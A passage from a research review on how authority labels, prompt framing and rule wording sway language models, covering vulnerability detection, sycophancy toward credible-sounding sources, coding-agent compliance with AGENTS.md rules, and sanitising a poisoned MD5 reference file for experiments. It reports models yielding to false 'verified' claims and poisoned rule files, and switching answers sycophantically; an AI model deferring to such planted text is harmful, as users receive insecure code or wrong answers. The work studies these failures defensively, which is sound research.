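Shahriar and colleagues compared labels with framing on the same code. They asked eight models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, using a reassuring and an alarming version of each prompt. Prompts described the code's author as either a security expert who had worked at Google's Project Zero or a newly hired junior developer. They said that an earlier analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. They stressed either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed flaw. The task was either to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to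 identify violations.

The table shows how many percentage points more of the vulnerable functions four of the models flagged with the alarming version.

| Model | Author | Earlier verdict | Stakes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | −9 | 21 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 28 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 41 | 35 | 30 |

Changing the stakes or the task shifted every model's results in the expected direction, but the author label had little effect on the three commercial models. GPT 5.2 even flagged slightly fewer flaws when the prompt named a junior developer or mentioned a verdict of "vulnerable". The average effect can be near zero even when individual verdicts change, because opposite changes cancel out. When the prompt named the junior developer instead of the expert, Claude changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable on 12 flawed functions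 and from vulnerable to safe on 15.

The other changes, like the earlier verdicts, mostly affected how readily the models flagged code. When the task changed from verifying compliance to finding violations, Claude's detection rate rose by 17 points and its false-positive rate by 23. The two tasks aren't equivalent, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, so some change in the verdicts is reasonable.

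For several open models, most of the author effect came from extra trust in the expert. The expert label lowered detection by 7 to 17 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the junior label raised it by at most 7 points. A strong authority label on a reference might reduce scrutiny in the same way. However, these labels were attached to code the model was reviewing, not to a reference it had to follow.

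Framing can also determine whether a model answers. When Guzmán Lorenzo presented the obfuscated simulation in security terms, Opus refused in all five runs. With a practical framing, it refused in one of five. Counting those refusals as override would greatly exaggerate the model's ability to spot the wrong names.

### The same claim under different labels

The cleanest experiments on authority labels use factual questions. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added one sentence to trivia questions, attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, this overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

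Kumar and Chopra then varied the source wording on five open-weight models while keeping the wrong answer the same. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and "verified" changed the most in all five. A factual note that endorsed no answer changed at most 2.9% of answers, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the effect.

Labels also affect newer models, some much more than others. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same answers to the user or to a more credible source, such as a textbook, an expert or a lookup tool. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the suggested answer 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%.

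Opus 5's resistance also led it to reject many valid corrections, because in half of these questions a model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was right. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they told models not to give in to users. The instructions were only about users, but they also made models less willing to accept answers from credible sources. A warning against a poisoned rule file could similarly make a model less willing to follow correct documentation.

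Source labels can affect which claim a model accepts even when it has no prior knowledge to override. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. If code models behave this way, a bad rule repeated in three project files might outweigh official documentation that appears once.

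Weakening a label seems less effective than strengthening it. In Bronder's colour-code task, Opus 5 adopted 14 of 24 false codes from an ordinary tool record and 15 of 24 from a record marked "unchecked". But when the record was true, the model gave the right code in 11 of 12 cases without the marking and 3 of 12 with it. The "unchecked" record also contained nine other new fields in a different layout, so the label may not have caused the drop.

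Bronder's results also varied between runs. In a repeat test of the ordinary tool record four days later, adoption fell from 14 to 7 of 24. Another version used a prompt that included advance notice of the records and an instruction to inspect them. Opus 5 adopted 57 of 60 false codes from tool results and all 60 from plain text, which suggests that presenting a record as part of the task can matter more than where it appears.

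A test on legal-style documents found a similarly weak effect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) replaced a statement that a clause was in force with one that no amendment was on record. After the change, one reviewer model caught 16% of outdated clauses, up from 7%, and another caught 41%, up from 31%. False alarms also rose, and the test covered only nine clauses.

### The wording of a rule

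The grammar of an instruction can change how often a coding agent follows it, even when the label stays the same. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one harmless rule to the instruction files of 86 coding tasks. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. Agents would be unlikely to write that comment unprompted, so the compliance rate measures how often they adopted the rule. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every such function had the comment.

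| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify a function…" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Never add or modify a function without…" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Sonnet 5's rate ranged from 17% to 72% across wordings of effectively the same rule. Including a reason helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt Sonnet 5, so a wording that works for one model may not work for another. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, and the two open models ran in different agent software from the Claude models.

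In experiments on false references, a low adoption rate may therefore have little to do with judgement. If Sonnet 5 ignored a rule requiring MD5 that was worded as a prohibition, it might have recognised the danger, or it might follow rules worded that way less often. Testing it on a correct rule with the same wording would help distinguish these explanations.

### How to sanitise a poisoned reference

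Test programs often contain cues that reveal the answer. *OpenAnt* (2026) points out that file names in the Juliet Test Suite, a large public collection of vulnerable programs, can include phrases such as "SQL_Injection". A model could report the right flaw from the name alone.

Suppose the MD5 experiment uses a file called `poisoned_auth.py`. It contains a function called `insecure_hash`, a comment reading "BUG: should use Argon2" and the heading "ground truth". An experimenter could sanitise it as follows:

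1. Remove the comment. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) does this for Juliet by deleting every comment, including those that mark flaws and fixes.
2. Give the file, function and variables neutral names, such as `auth.py` and `hash_password`. A name like `secure_hash` would introduce a new cue in the opposite direction.
3. Search for less obvious cues. *Beyond True or False* (2026) also replaces revealing printed messages and removes markers that separate good code from bad, and *VulnLLM-R* (2025) deletes package declarations at the top of Java files.
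4. Run the program to confirm that it still behaves as before. The call to MD5 has to stay, because it is the error under test.
5. Make the same edits to the correct reference, so that the two files still differ only in the hashing method.
6. Rerun every condition, first with the original label and then with a neutral one such as "project notes".

Step 5 matters because comments affect coding performance in other ways. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), correct comments from a stronger model raised a weaker model's success rate by 17.2% on average. Comments describing a wrong solution left the rate unchanged, and comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. If an experimenter removed comments only from the poisoned file, the results might change because the model lost useful explanations.

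Changing the label separately from the other cues shows how each affects the result. In this hypothetical example, the model attempts the same 100 password tasks under four conditions. The table shows how many programs use plain MD5 under each.

| Label | Giveaway cues left in | Giveaway cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Ground truth" | 40 | 70 |
| "Project notes" | 20 | 50 |

With the strong label, the cues reduce the number of MD5 programs from 70 to 40, so an experimenter who left them in would credit the model with 30 overrides that depended on hints. With the cues removed, changing the label from neutral to strong raises the number from 50 to 70, so 20 cases of deference depend on the label. The two effects can partly cancel out, so an experiment with both the cues and the strong label gives 40, close to the 50 from a sanitised file with a neutral label.

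If a company heads its rule files "ground truth", that label is more realistic than the neutral one, and 70 is the best estimate of what its developers would see. Comparing 70 with the neutral result shows how much of it comes from the heading.

Guzmán Lorenzo's study contains hints that leaked cues matter in practice. When the misleading names sounded like malware (e.g. `exfil_range`), Opus discarded them and worked out new ones from the algorithm. In another test, where a comment revealed that the code was part of research, the main wrong names remained in two of three runs instead of every run. The first result comes from a single run, and both samples are too small to measure the size of the effect.

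Experimenters remove warnings but leave the error in place to test whether the model can recognise it unaided. Cleaning inputs as a defence can involve the same edits, but the aim is to remove the error itself or text that makes it look trustworthy. Liu and Gao cite an earlier study of false safety claims in code comments, in which keeping the comments from the model worked better than telling it to distrust them. Filtering out comments would also remove accurate ones, such as a colleague's note that a function still uses MD5.
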